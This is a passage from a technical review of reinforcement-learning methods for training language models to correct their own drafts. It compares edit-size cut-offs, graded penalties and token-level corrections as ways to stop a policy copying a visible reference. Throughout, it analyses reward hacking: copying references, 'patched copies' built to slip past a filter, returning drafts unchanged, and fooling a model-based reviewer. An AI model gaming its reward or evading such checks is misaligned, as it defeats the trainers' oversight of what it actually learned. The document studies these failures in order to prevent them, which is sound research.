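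In *QiMeng-PRepair*, every draft fails its tests, so repeating it always earns 0 and any edit with a chance of passing is better. This training also doesn't reward the policy for recognising correct code. After similar training for *PreciseCoder*, the share of correct programs that a model left unchanged when asked to fix them fell from 30.6% to 19.3%.

Revision size may also depend on whether the policy wrote the draft. If training covers both attempts, the policy can earn more reward by improving its drafts, which leaves less to revise. It can't do this when someone else supplies the faulty programs.

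A policy that can correct another model's mistakes may not be able to correct its own. In a programming experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the Pair-SFT model fixed 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. But revising its own programs lowered the Pair-SFT model's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the other model's programs were all wrong, whereas some of the policies' own were correct, so the policies also had to decide which ones to change.

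Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference on MATH, with less of this problem. As fine-tuning went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting the original model's drafts and worse at correcting its own.

Still, training on a policy's own drafts can make its edits larger. *RLEF* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 models to write a program, read the results of running it and try again. Before training, the models often repeated the same program even when the results showed errors. Afterwards, they made larger edits and fixed errors more reliably. They were worse at fixing errors when given random feedback instead of the real results, so they had learned to use those results.

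*RLEF* fits the explanation based on reward better than the one based on who wrote the draft. When the policy is shown that its program failed, repeating the program would not increase its reward, just as in *QiMeng-PRepair*. In SCoRe, the policy isn't told whether the draft is wrong, so leaving it unchanged is often safer.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the kinds of revision that the policy sometimes produces, so the starting model limits what it can do. Supervised training depends more on its examples. Training on minimal fixes made a model's edits smaller, while training on the pairs of Qwen drafts and Gemini revisions taught a model to make its second attempt differ from its first, which it had hardly done before.

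The wording of the prompt could also affect the size of revisions. SCoRe instructs the policy to correct any error "and rewrite the solution", which might encourage larger changes than a request to preserve the draft. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the two wordings, but one clause affected the models in *When Models Edit Too Much*, so a difference is plausible.

### Large edits with nothing to copy

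The prompts in *QiMeng-PRepair* and *When Models Edit Too Much* contained the problem and the faulty program but no reference solution, so the rewriting in these studies cannot be copying from a visible reference. A large edit alone therefore does not prove that a policy copied. If rewards and edit ratios rise together in a run with a visible reference, the policy may be copying, or it may have learned to solve each problem from scratch.

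A model could still have copied a solution from memory. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested this by having models reword correct programs before inserting the bugs. Edit precision rose from 73.0% to about 76% with the reworded programs. It should have fallen if the models under test had been writing out the original solutions from memory, because their output would have differed from the reworded programs in more places. Memory may have had a small effect on the results, but it does not seem to explain why the models rewrote so much.

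In experiments with planted bugs, a precise repair looks the same as a copied answer, because the faulty program is the reference solution with a small change. Undoing that change reproduces the reference exactly, while a rewrite usually moves away from it. On such data, a filter that flagged revisions close to the reference would reject the most precise repairs and accept the rewrites.

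## Using edit size in training: cut-offs, penalties and restricted edits

The simplest way to use edit size in training is to set a cut-off and withhold the reward from any revision that changes too much of the draft. A trainer can also apply a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, or let the model correct only one step or a few tokens. Researchers have tested penalties and restricted edits, though mostly to prevent over-editing rather than copying. The cut-off filter described below is a reconstruction and does not come from a published study.

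### A filter with a cut-off

GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so the trainer samples several revisions of one draft:

1. Sample a draft from the policy.
2. Sample a group of revisions, each from the same prompt and draft.
3. Check each revision's final answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
4. For each correct revision, compute the edit distance from the draft and divide it by the length of the longer text.
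5. If this ratio exceeds the cut-off, set the reward to zero, remove the rollout from the group, or multiply the reward by a factor below 1.
6. Calculate the advantages and update the policy.

The filter applies only to correct revisions because wrong ones already earn 0. If the trainer also removed wrong revisions with large edits, there might be no wrong revisions left to compare with the correct ones.

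Suppose a group contains four revisions of a wrong draft. Two copy the reference in full, one repairs the draft and one fails. The cut-off catches both copies, and the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the copies | Rewards (copy, copy, repair, failure) | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of the repair | Advantage of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
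| Reward set to zero | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Removed from the group | 1, 0 (repair and failure only) | no gradient | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward halved | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward cut by a fifth | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 0 | +0.15 | +0.35 | −0.65 |

Giving the copies zero reward discourages them as much as the failure and triples the advantage of the repair. Removing the copies from training also favours the repair, but they then become less likely only because the repair becomes more likely. Reducing their reward slightly still reinforces copying, though less than it reinforces the repair.

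The removal figures assume the trainer recalculates the mean without the copies. If the trainer keeps the old mean of 0.75, the repair's advantage stays at +0.25.

Zeroing a revision's reward is riskier than removing the revision from training when the filter makes a mistake. If a large revision is a new solution that the policy worked out itself, zeroing its reward trains the policy against correct reasoning, while removing it only wastes the example.

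With SCoRe's progress bonus, the trainer also has to decide whether to zero the total reward for a large rewrite, or only the revision's correctness reward before calculating the bonus. If the draft and the rewrite are both correct, the second option gives a total of 0 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −10, the same penalty as for changing a correct draft into a wrong answer.

### Groups without a successful repair

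The filter can discourage copying only if something else in the group earns a reward. If a group has two copies and two failures, zeroing the copies' rewards leaves all four revisions with a reward of 0. The policy then learns nothing from the group, so GRPO neither reinforces copying nor discourages it.

A filter would work slowly if it were added after copying had become common, because few groups of revisions would then contain a successful repair. Suppose 30% of attempted repairs succeed. If 1% of revisions are copies, about 94% of groups of eight contain at least one successful repair. If 90% are copies, only about 22% do.

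A negative reward for large edits would not solve this. If half the revisions are copies that earn −0.5 and half are failures that earn 0, the mean reward is −0.25. The copies then have an advantage of −0.25 and the failures have one of +0.25, so training would reinforce wrong revisions.

### A penalty that grows with the edit

A cut-off treats a revision just below it and one just above it very differently. *QiMeng-PRepair* instead uses a graded penalty, in a method called Edit-Aware GRPO (EA-GRPO). Failed repairs earn 0 and correct ones normally earn 1. When the share of correct repairs in a group reaches a threshold, each correct repair i earns

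$$R_i = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{e_i - \bar{e}}{s}\right)$$

Here e is the edit ratio, which is the size of the edit in lines divided by the length of the faulty program. Its mean ē and standard deviation s are taken over only the correct repairs in the group. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is always between 0 and 1, so the penalty cannot exceed β. The calculation does not need a reference solution.

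The accuracy threshold is meant to let the policy learn to fix programs before it has to keep its edits small. In the main Python run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 0.8 and β was 0.05. Each group had eight rollouts, so the penalty applied only if at least seven were correct.

EA-GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can greatly enlarge the effect of a penalty of at most 0.05. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two correct repairs change 80% of the lines and the other correct ones change 10%. If one rollout fails, each large repair has an advantage of about +0.32 and each small one +0.40, so training reinforces both. If all eight are correct, rewards differ only because of edit size, and each large repair has an advantage of −1.73 and each small one +0.58. In such a group β cancels out, so a penalty of 0.05 has the same effect as one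 of 0.25.

The table compares ordinary GRPO with EA-GRPO. Tight fixes use no more line edits than the known fix.

| Model and language | Passes tests | Tight fix | At least one pass in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.52% → 79.05% | 34.27% → 67.96% | 88.43% → 81.09% |
| 7B, Python | 89.82% → 91.19% | 47.44% → 81.62% | 91.93% → 93.22% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.90% → 52.64% | 18.55% → 37.40% | 65.44% → 69.93% |
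| 7B, Verilog | 68.37% → 68.66% | 8.49% → 68.11% | 72.89% → 72.75% |

Tight fixes became far more common in all four models, and three of them also passed slightly more tests. The smaller Python model's single-attempt pass rate fell by 1.5 points, and its pass rate over ten attempts fell by 7.3 points, to below the untrained model's 86.48%. Ten attempts solved barely more problems than one, so the model was apparently producing the same repair each time. That is a drawback for further reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to compare.

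Of the larger Verilog model's passing fixes, 99% were tight. However, models had inserted both the training and test bugs into programs from the same collection, so some of the gain may come from practice at undoing that kind of bug.

The accuracy threshold seems to have mattered little. When the researchers removed it from the 7B Python run and kept β at 0.05, the model passed 90.73% of tests and made tight fixes 81.74% of the time, almost the same as before. Raising β to 0.25 with the threshold in place lowered the two figures to 88.78% and 77.93%. The best settings vary between datasets, according to the paper.

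EA-GRPO would have a weakness against reference copying that these experiments could not reveal, because the prompts contained no reference. It compares correct revisions only with one another. If every correct revision in a group copies the same reference, their edit ratios are about equal and the penalty favours none of them. If one revision changes only the final answer, copying it from the reference, that revision gets the highest reward.

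### Scaling the penalty to the task

Some tasks need large edits, so a penalty can take into account how much a person changed. In CROCODIL, Zhong and colleagues train a model to make a requested change to a function that another model wrote. Edit size here is their combined count of changed characters and lines. If the model's edit has size D_m and the developer's own edit for the same request has size D_h, the reward is

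$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h} \times (0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}})$$

The first factor rewards similarity to the original function. In the second, b is 1 if the code builds, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. Because the factors are multiplied, a small edit that breaks the build gets a reward of zero.

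The table gives the reward for four outputs, assuming that the developer changed 100 characters on one line.

| Output | Similarity factor | Test factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct edit of the developer's size | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fully correct edit twice that size | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fully correct edit ten times that size | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Unchanged function that builds and passes the old tests | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

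Returning the function unchanged can therefore earn as much reward as a completely correct edit twice as large as the developer's, and far more than a correct rewrite.

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, which edited most heavily of the five models they studied, on 355 tasks. Its average edit size on functions written by Qwen3.5 fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on their relative scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks it solved both before and after training, the average fell less, from 0.31 to 0.22. Much of the overall reduction came from tasks that the model got wrong before training, after training or both.

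Even so, on these functions the share of its edits that built rose from 32.7% to 41.5%, and the share that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Prompting for the smallest possible change had no consistent effect on edit size.

### When doing nothing earns the most

The trained CROCODIL model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases, although every task required a change. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity reward, which they say made the model more likely to leave code unchanged when it could not work out the edit. The unchanged function built successfully in only 19% to 37% of these cases, depending on which model had written it.

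The trained model also made some edits too small. One task was to replace an error type called `LexError` with one called `Reject`. The untrained model made the replacement, while the trained model kept `LexError` and changed something else.

An upper limit on edit size can have the same effect in correction training, because an unchanged draft always passes. Suppose the policy starts with the MATH accuracies of Kumar and colleagues' base model, and a correct final answer earns 1. Leaving every draft unchanged earns 0.53 on average, while revising as the base model did earns 0.41. If the reference is visible and copying succeeds 98% of the time, as assumed earlier, full copying would earn about 0.98. A cut-off that catches every full copy reduces that to 0. The policy can then earn more by never revising than by trying to repair its drafts.

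Rewarding improvement does not remove this problem at the start of training, because SCoRe's formula also gives the base model a lower average reward for revising its drafts than for leaving them unchanged.

The policy can also get around the cut-off, for a higher reward, by producing a patched copy, which passes the filter and still scores about 0.98. A cut-off that blocks every full copy could therefore lead the policy to produce patched copies instead.

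A trainer can discourage unchanged drafts by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward when a policy returns its input unchanged. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a penalty after a policy trained to rewrite search queries learned to return them as they were. In correction training, the penalty should apply only when the draft is wrong, since a correct draft needs no revision. Even then, a policy could avoid the penalty by changing a single word.

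### Rewarding necessary edits

*PreciseCoder* argues against using edit size as a training signal because it only weakly predicts whether a repair works. The researchers sampled 16 repairs for each task and measured the correlation between small edits and passing tests. It was 0.13 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for a 9-billion-parameter one, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their view, rewarding small edits therefore sacrifices some correctness.

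Their alternative gives credit for edits that fix a known fault. The training program starts from the reference repair, takes out the part that fixes one fault, and puts the model's edit in its place. If the resulting program passes the tests, the model has fixed that fault. The reward combines recall, here the share of faults fixed, with edit precision in an F1 score:

$$R = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{passes the tests}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1$$

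Suppose a program has one faulty line. A model that changes only that line and fixes it earns a reward of 1. If it also changes nine other lines harmlessly, its precision is 0.1 and its reward is about 0.73. If it fixes the fault but breaks one other line, the program fails. The reward is still 0.22 because the model found and fixed the original fault, whereas a reward based only on the tests would be 0.

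The training algorithm standardises the two terms separately before combining them. With groups of six, a passing repair always has a larger advantage than a failing one if the weight on F1 is below 0.37, and the weight here is one-third.

The table compares the three rewards on held-out programs with a fault in one line. The last column shows how often the models left an already correct program unchanged when asked to fix it.

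| Model size and training | Passes tests | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| 4B, *PreciseCoder* | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| 9B, GRPO | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% |
| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% |
| 9B, *PreciseCoder* | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
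| 27B, GRPO | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% |
| 27B, *PreciseCoder* | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

The evidence that penalizing edit size reduces correctness is mixed. EA-GRPO lowered the pass rate for the 4B and 9B models but not for the 27B model, and in *QiMeng-PRepair* it raised the pass rate in three of four cases. The weak correlation is a stronger argument against rewarding small edits regardless of outcome than against EA-GRPO, which compares edit sizes only among correct repairs.

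Much of *PreciseCoder*'s effect did not depend on penalising extra lines. When the researchers replaced F1 with recall, which does not count extra lines, the 4B model still edited only 3.8 lines on average and passed 57.2% of tests, the highest rate of any reward they tried. Its precision was lower, at 52.2%. Rewarding the model for fixing the right fault may have been enough to reduce wholesale rewriting.

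This reward also led the models to leave more correct programs unchanged, although training included none. EA-GRPO had a similar effect, but its 4B model still broke 18.8% of the correct programs, compared with 13.5% for *PreciseCoder*.

The method needs a test suite and a reference repair for each fault, so it suits programs with planted bugs better than written mathematics. It also doesn't prevent copying if the policy can see the reference repair, because an exact copy gets the maximum reward.

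### Correcting only the first wrong step

A trainer can limit what the model may write, instead of measuring the edit afterwards. In *InT*, Yang and colleagues show a model a problem, its own wrong solution and the reference. The model checks each step against the reference and writes a replacement, which they call an intervention, for the first wrong step. Later errors often follow from the first, so correcting them may be unnecessary.

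They discard any intervention that contains the final answer. The model then has to finish the solution itself from the corrected step, without seeing the reference. Interventions are usually under 200 tokens long, while a whole solution averages nearly 7,000.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 334 problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. They had the model continue repeatedly from different starting points and counted the problems it solved at least once.

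| Starting point | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The correct steps before the error | 31 |
| Those steps and the original wrong step | 29 |
| Those steps and an intervention written without the reference | 47 |
| Those steps and an intervention written with the reference | 80 |

The reference made the interventions much more useful, but the model still had to work out the rest of the solution. The counts may be unreliable, because several of the paper's average success rates are too low to match them at the stated 32 attempts per problem. The check for the final answer is also a limited safeguard, because an intervention could take the key idea from the reference without stating the answer.

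Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model only on the correct steps and the intervention that follows them. When they also included the rest of the successful solution, the number of problems the model could solve fell from 202 to 111 out of 235. They suggest that imitating a complete solution narrows the range of approaches the model later explores. After fine-tuning, they train the model with ordinary reinforcement learning.

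They also had the model rewrite its entire solution with the reference in view, so full rewrites can be compared with single-step edits. The middle column averages the scores on four sets of competition problems, two scored on a single attempt and two on the best of eight.

| Training | Average on new problems | Accuracy on training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0% | 13.5% |
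| Fine-tuning on references, then reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full rewrites, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning on interventions, then reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 28.8% |

Full rewrites improved accuracy on the training problems but led to worse results on new problems than reinforcement learning alone. Training directly on the references widened the gap further. Memorising solutions would produce this pattern, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how much of the rewrites came from the reference. They emphasise that the base model would rarely have written such text itself, which makes it harder to learn from. Interventions avoid this problem because the model wrote most of the training text itself.

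### Training on a few tokens

A trainer can restrict the correction further by changing the model's probabilities only at the tokens responsible for an error. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version called RLMEC, which uses a second model as the reward model to rewrite wrong solutions with as few changes as possible. The reward model receives the reference solution and was trained for the task on examples by Claude 2.

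The training program uses the reward model's probability for each token as a score. It subtracts 0.5 and, for wrong solutions, limits the result to between −0.1 and 0. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 0, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets −0.1. This discourages the tokens that a minimal correction would replace, without penalizing the others. Separately, the program trains the policy to imitate the corrected solution, with extra weight on the changed tokens, which it finds by Levenshtein distance.

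Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, achieve something similar without training a reward model. Their student model solves geometry problems from a diagram. When it gets one wrong, a frozen teacher receives the student's solution, a reference solution and a written description of the diagram, with an instruction to correct the errors using the smallest possible edits. The teacher does not write a correction. It only assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote, and training uses a token only if

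$$k_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) > 0$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, k is 1.79 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.95, k is negative and training ignores the token. In one wrong solution, the student had mistaken one side of a right triangle for another. A teacher given only the diagram description disfavoured 224 of the 515 tokens, including many in correct passages. A teacher given the minimal-edit instruction, the reference and the student's solution disfavoured only the phrase containing the mistake.

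On average, training used about 2% of the tokens in wrong solutions. It applied ordinary GRPO to correct solutions. The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter student on two sets of visual mathematics problems.

| Training | Geometry3K | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 44.7% | 42.1% |
| Teacher with diagram description, all tokens | 48.7% | 40.0% |
| Minimal-edit teacher, 8B | 55.4% | 45.8% |
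| Minimal-edit teacher, 8B, without the reference | 47.1% | 43.8% |
| Minimal-edit teacher, 2B | 49.8% | 46.9% |

Removing the reference lowered both scores, so the reference seems to have helped the teacher find the errors. The minimal-edit method's advantage over the teacher that scored all tokens is harder to interpret, because the minimal-edit method also rewarded correct solutions. With an 8-billion-parameter student, the two methods were nearly equal.

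Training became unstable when Ye and colleagues used every token, or a random 2%, instead of the selected tokens. The teacher could see the student's solution and had been told to preserve its correct parts, so it gave high probabilities to most tokens because they were already there. The selection rule removed this copying effect.

This approach gives the student little opportunity to copy the reference, because the student never sees it and training only makes some of the student's own tokens less likely, without supplying replacement text.

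In experiments on a different task, training only on the corrected tokens worked better than training on the complete texts that contained them. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, taught a 32-billion-parameter model to obey instructions about how to reason, such as which language to use. An editor found the first violation, replaced it with a correction averaging less than two tokens, and let the model continue. Training on the complete corrected texts raised compliance from 13% to 40%, while training only on the corrected tokens in the same texts raised it to 87%. On kinds of instruction absent from training, compliance reached 5% with the first method and 68% with the second.

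AIR-OPD restricts both the information from the reference and the tokens used in training. Li, He and colleagues (2026), who present the method in *Learning from Evolving Errors*, warn that when a teacher is given a full reference solution, the student may learn to imitate that solution instead of correcting errors. They call this the "solution-conditioned shortcut risk". To reduce it, a guidance generator reads the reference, quotes the student's first flawed step and writes a short hint for fixing it. Rule-based checks reject hints that reveal the final answer.

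The teacher sees the hint instead of the reference and guides the student only from the flawed step until the teacher's corrections become negligible. The student then tries again with the hint. If it fails, the generator writes a new hint for the new error, for up to three rounds. On three sets of competition problems, this improved average accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points over the best other method tested. The other methods included GRPO and a teacher with the full reference.

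## Choosing the cut-off and counting its mistakes

A trainer who filters correct revisions by edit size has to choose a cut-off above which edits are rejected. Any cut-off can lead the filter to reject a genuine repair (a false positive) or let through a reference copy (a false negative). Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the policy copies, which the trainer usually doesn't know.

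### The same filter at different rates of copying

Suppose a filter catches 90% of copies and wrongly rejects 8% of repairs. Both rates are invented for illustration. Precision here means the share of rejected revisions that really are copies. If a share p of the correct revisions are copies and the rest are repairs, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p + 0.08\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 correct revisions.

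| Copies among 1,000 | Copies rejected | Copies missed | Repairs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 40 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 72 | 56% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 79 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

With 10 copies, the trainer loses about nine repairs for every copy removed. If the filter succeeds, copies become rarer and its precision falls. A cut-off that suits the start of a training run may therefore do more harm than good later.

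The number of rejections is a poor indicator of whether rare copying is happening, since the filter rejects 88 revisions when there are 10 copies and 80 when there are none. In principle, a trainer who knows both error rates can calculate the share of copies, p, from the rejected share, q, using p = (q − 0.08)/0.82. If the filter rejects 16.2% of revisions, p is 10%. But if it actually rejects 10% of repairs instead of 8%, the same 16.2% gives a p under 8%, and a rejected share of 8.8% would give a negative share of copies.

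Fresh solutions lower the filter's precision. Suppose the 1,000 revisions include 100 copies, 100 fresh solutions and 800 repairs, and the filter rejects fresh solutions as often as copies. It then rejects 90 copies, 90 fresh solutions and 64 repairs, and precision falls from 56% to 37%.

A strict filter would leave a policy with no rewarded answer on problems it can solve only by starting again, and this loss can be serious. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) compared correcting a faulty program with writing one from the task description. Depending on the setting, models solved between 8% and 43% of the examples only when they wrote the program from scratch, and between 30% and 71% only when they corrected the faulty one.

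### Weighing one mistake against the other

A trainer can compare cut-offs with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of copies each cut-off catches against the share of repairs it rejects. The rates in this table are again invented, and the edit ratio is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The last two columns add up missed copies and rejected repairs among 1,000 correct revisions.

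| Cut-off | Copies caught | Repairs rejected | Mistakes with 100 copies | Mistakes with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1% | 59 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 3% | 52 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 8% | 82 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 97% | 25% | 228 | 248 |

If a missed copy and a lost repair do equal harm, the best cut-off is 0.8 when there are 100 copies, and using no filter is best when there are 10. If a missed copy does five times as much harm, the best cut-off for 100 copies is 0.6.

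More generally, a lower cut-off is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{\text{extra share of copies caught}}{\text{extra share of repairs rejected}} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a lost repair}}{\text{cost of a missed copy}}$$

If missing a copy and losing a repair are equally harmful, and 10% of the samples are copies, lowering the cut-off is worthwhile only if it catches at least nine more percentage points of copies for each additional percentage point of repairs lost. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 catches 12.5 points for each point lost, but lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 catches only three. A lost repair does more harm if the trainer gives it a reward of zero than if the trainer leaves it out.

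*Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) measures a trade-off of this kind, though not for edit distance. Solutions are written with guidance from a reference, and the threshold sets how much support each must have from the student, the model in training. The researchers removed the final answer from the reference and tried several thresholds on 197 problems that Qwen3-8B found hard. At 0.1, little of the reference leaked into the solutions, but only six were correct. At 0.001, 119 were correct, but one measure of dependence on the reference rose to 14.02%. The researchers chose 0.02, which gave 31 correct solutions and a dependence of 5.41%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would have added 15 correct solutions but more than doubled the average leakage.

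### Why early errors need large edits

An average error rate can hide the fact that a filter treats some repairs much more harshly than others. Suppose a draft has T steps and its first error is at step k. If every step from the error onwards has to change, and the number of steps stays the same, the repair changes this share of the draft:

$$\frac{T - k + 1}{T}$$

A repair that rewrites every step from the error onward changes 18% of a 60-step draft if the error is at step 50, and 97% if it is at step 3. A cut-off of 0.6 rejects every such repair when the error is at step 24 or earlier, however well the policy reasoned. In longer drafts, this happens at more error positions.

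| Steps in the draft | Change needed for an error at step 3 | Change needed for an error at step 50 | Error positions whose repairs fail a cut-off of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 97% | 18% | 1 to 24 |
| 120 | 98% | 59% | 1 to 48 |
| 240 | 99% | 80% | 1 to 96 |

The best available data on where errors occur come from Yang and colleagues, who report that more than 60% of first errors come after step 50 (elsewhere in the paper, they put the share at over 70%). In drafts of up to 125 steps, repairs of all those errors would pass a cut-off of 0.6, so the filter would reject fewer than 40% of repairs.

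That reassurance doesn't hold for longer drafts. Step 50 is near the end of a 60-step draft but only about a fifth of the way through a 240-step one. Many of their drafts were long, since they count each line break as the end of a step and their solutions averaged nearly 7,000 tokens. In one, the model wrongly assumed at step 14 that a sequence with finitely many different blocks of 2,025 terms must eventually repeat. It continued to at least step 145 and concluded that the answer was infinite, when the correct answer was 2,026. Changing everything from step 14 onwards would alter at least 91% of that solution.

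The error positions are also less certain than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro located them under instructions to ignore any error that the solution later recovered from, so the first false statement in a solution may come before the "first error".

The formula gives nearly the worst case, because it counts a step as changed even if only one number in it is different. If correcting an early mistake changes five of the 20 tokens in each later step, an error at step 3 of 60 requires a token edit ratio of only about 0.24. To get a ratio that low, the policy would have to keep its old wording and change only the tokens the correction affects. If it corrects the step and then rewrites the rest of the solution from scratch, most of the wording will probably change too.

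### What repeated rejection teaches

A filter that rejects 8% of repairs at random mainly wastes some training data. If the rejected 8% were instead all the repairs of early errors, the policy would get no reward for learning to fix those errors.

Under GRPO, the filter can reinforce a patched copy and penalize genuine repairs. Suppose a draft goes wrong at step 3 and the trainer gives rejected revisions a reward of zero. A group of eight revisions has three genuine repairs, all above the cut-off, four failures and one patched copy. The patched copy earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Before any division by the standard deviation, the patched copy has an advantage of +0.875, and each genuine repair has −0.125, the same as a failure.

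The policy would therefore learn to leave early errors uncorrected and fix only the last line. Even without patched copies, most of its successful training examples would involve errors near the end of a solution, and it might learn to check only there. No published experiment appears to have measured this bias. A trainer could look for it by reporting false-positive rates separately for early, middle and late errors.

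### Alternatives to a single cut-off

One alternative is to set the limit relative to the smallest known fix. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does something similar when it scores program repairs. It credits up to two lines beyond the known fix for a one-line bug, and up to one for a longer bug, but only if the repair fails without the extra lines. In the remainder problem, the smallest fix changes only the remainder, one of the draft's five main numbers. An allowance of two more numbers would accept the repair that replaces the 8 with 1, which changes three numbers, and reject the full copy, which changes four.

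A trainer can also adjust the limit to the error's position, for example by setting it 10 percentage points above the share of change given by the formula above. For a 60-step draft, the limit would be 28% for an error at step 50, and there would be no limit for an error at step 3. Adjusting for length alone would not help, because an error a fifth of the way through requires the same share of change in a short draft as in a long one.

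A third method checks only whether the revision keeps the correct steps before the error. The table compares these methods on 60-step drafts, assuming the reference also has 60 steps and shares none with the draft.

| Method | Repair of an error at step 3 | Full copy, error at step 3 | Full copy, error at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off of 0.6 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Smallest known fix plus two steps | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
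| Limit adjusted for error position | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Sound opening must survive | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The methods based on the known fix and the error's position avoid false positives on early errors by not detecting copies there. When a genuine repair has to change 58 of 60 steps, edit size can't distinguish it from a copy.

Checking the opening does better in the table, but only because the draft and the reference are assumed to share no steps. If the error is at step 3, the revision has to keep only the first two steps, which may just restate the problem, so a copy of a reference that opens the same way would pass. If the error is at step 1, there are no earlier steps to check. All four methods also accept a patched copy, and a revision that keeps 49 sound steps and then copies the end of the reference.

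Keeping the correct steps at the start of a solution seems to help training. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on their single-step corrections alone, it solved 162 of 235 problems, compared with 202 when they included the correct steps before each correction.

But the check needs an accurate error position. In the sample with the repeating sequence, the model that looked for mistakes placed the same false claim at step 14 in one passage and at steps 25 to 34 in another. If a filter used step 25 as the error position, it would require revisions to keep the faulty step 14 and would reject one that corrected it.

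The remaining option is to send borderline revisions to a reviewer. With the invented rates from the earlier table, suppose a trainer rejects everything above 0.9, accepts everything up to 0.6 and sends the rest to review. The reviewer would see 40 of the 100 copies and 63 of the 900 repairs. If the reviewer is right nine times in ten, the process rejects 86 copies and about 15 repairs in total, for a precision of 85%, compared with 56% for a single cut-off of 0.6.

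The process still misses 14 copies, 10 of which never reach the reviewer because their edits are too small. It also needs about 100 reviews per 1,000 correct revisions, which is too many for people in a large training run. If a language model does the reviewing, the policy may learn to write copies that the reviewer accepts.

### Calibrating on planted errors

To measure false positives, a trainer needs revisions that are certainly not copies. One way to get them is to plant errors in correct solutions and have the policy fix them with no reference in the prompt. After excluding solutions the policy wrote from scratch and problems it may have memorised, the trainer can calculate the false-positive rate as the share of the remaining repairs above the cut-off. To measure false negatives, the trainer can show the policy the reference, tell it to copy, and count how many copies pass the filter.

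Small samples are a problem when copying is rare. If the filter rejects 8% of 200 test repairs, the true rejection rate for repairs could easily be anywhere from 4% to 12%. With 10 copies per 1,000 revisions, the filter's precision could then be between 7% and 19%.

The trainer also has to measure the test edits, because a prompt doesn't reliably control their size. *Projected Distillation* (2026) asked a model for a minimal correction and then for progressively larger rewrites of the same attempt. The two larger versions were 3.2 and 3.9 times the size of the minimal edit, so the paper identified each version by its measured size rather than by the request.

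In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to plant errors on a large scale, although they used the results to train a model that scores reasoning. They took 3,000 school mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems, each with a sound chain of reasoning, and had a language model write several flawed versions of each chain. The model used seven types of error per subject. In mathematics, these include arithmetic slips, wrong operations, forgotten cases, confused units and stopping at an intermediate value.

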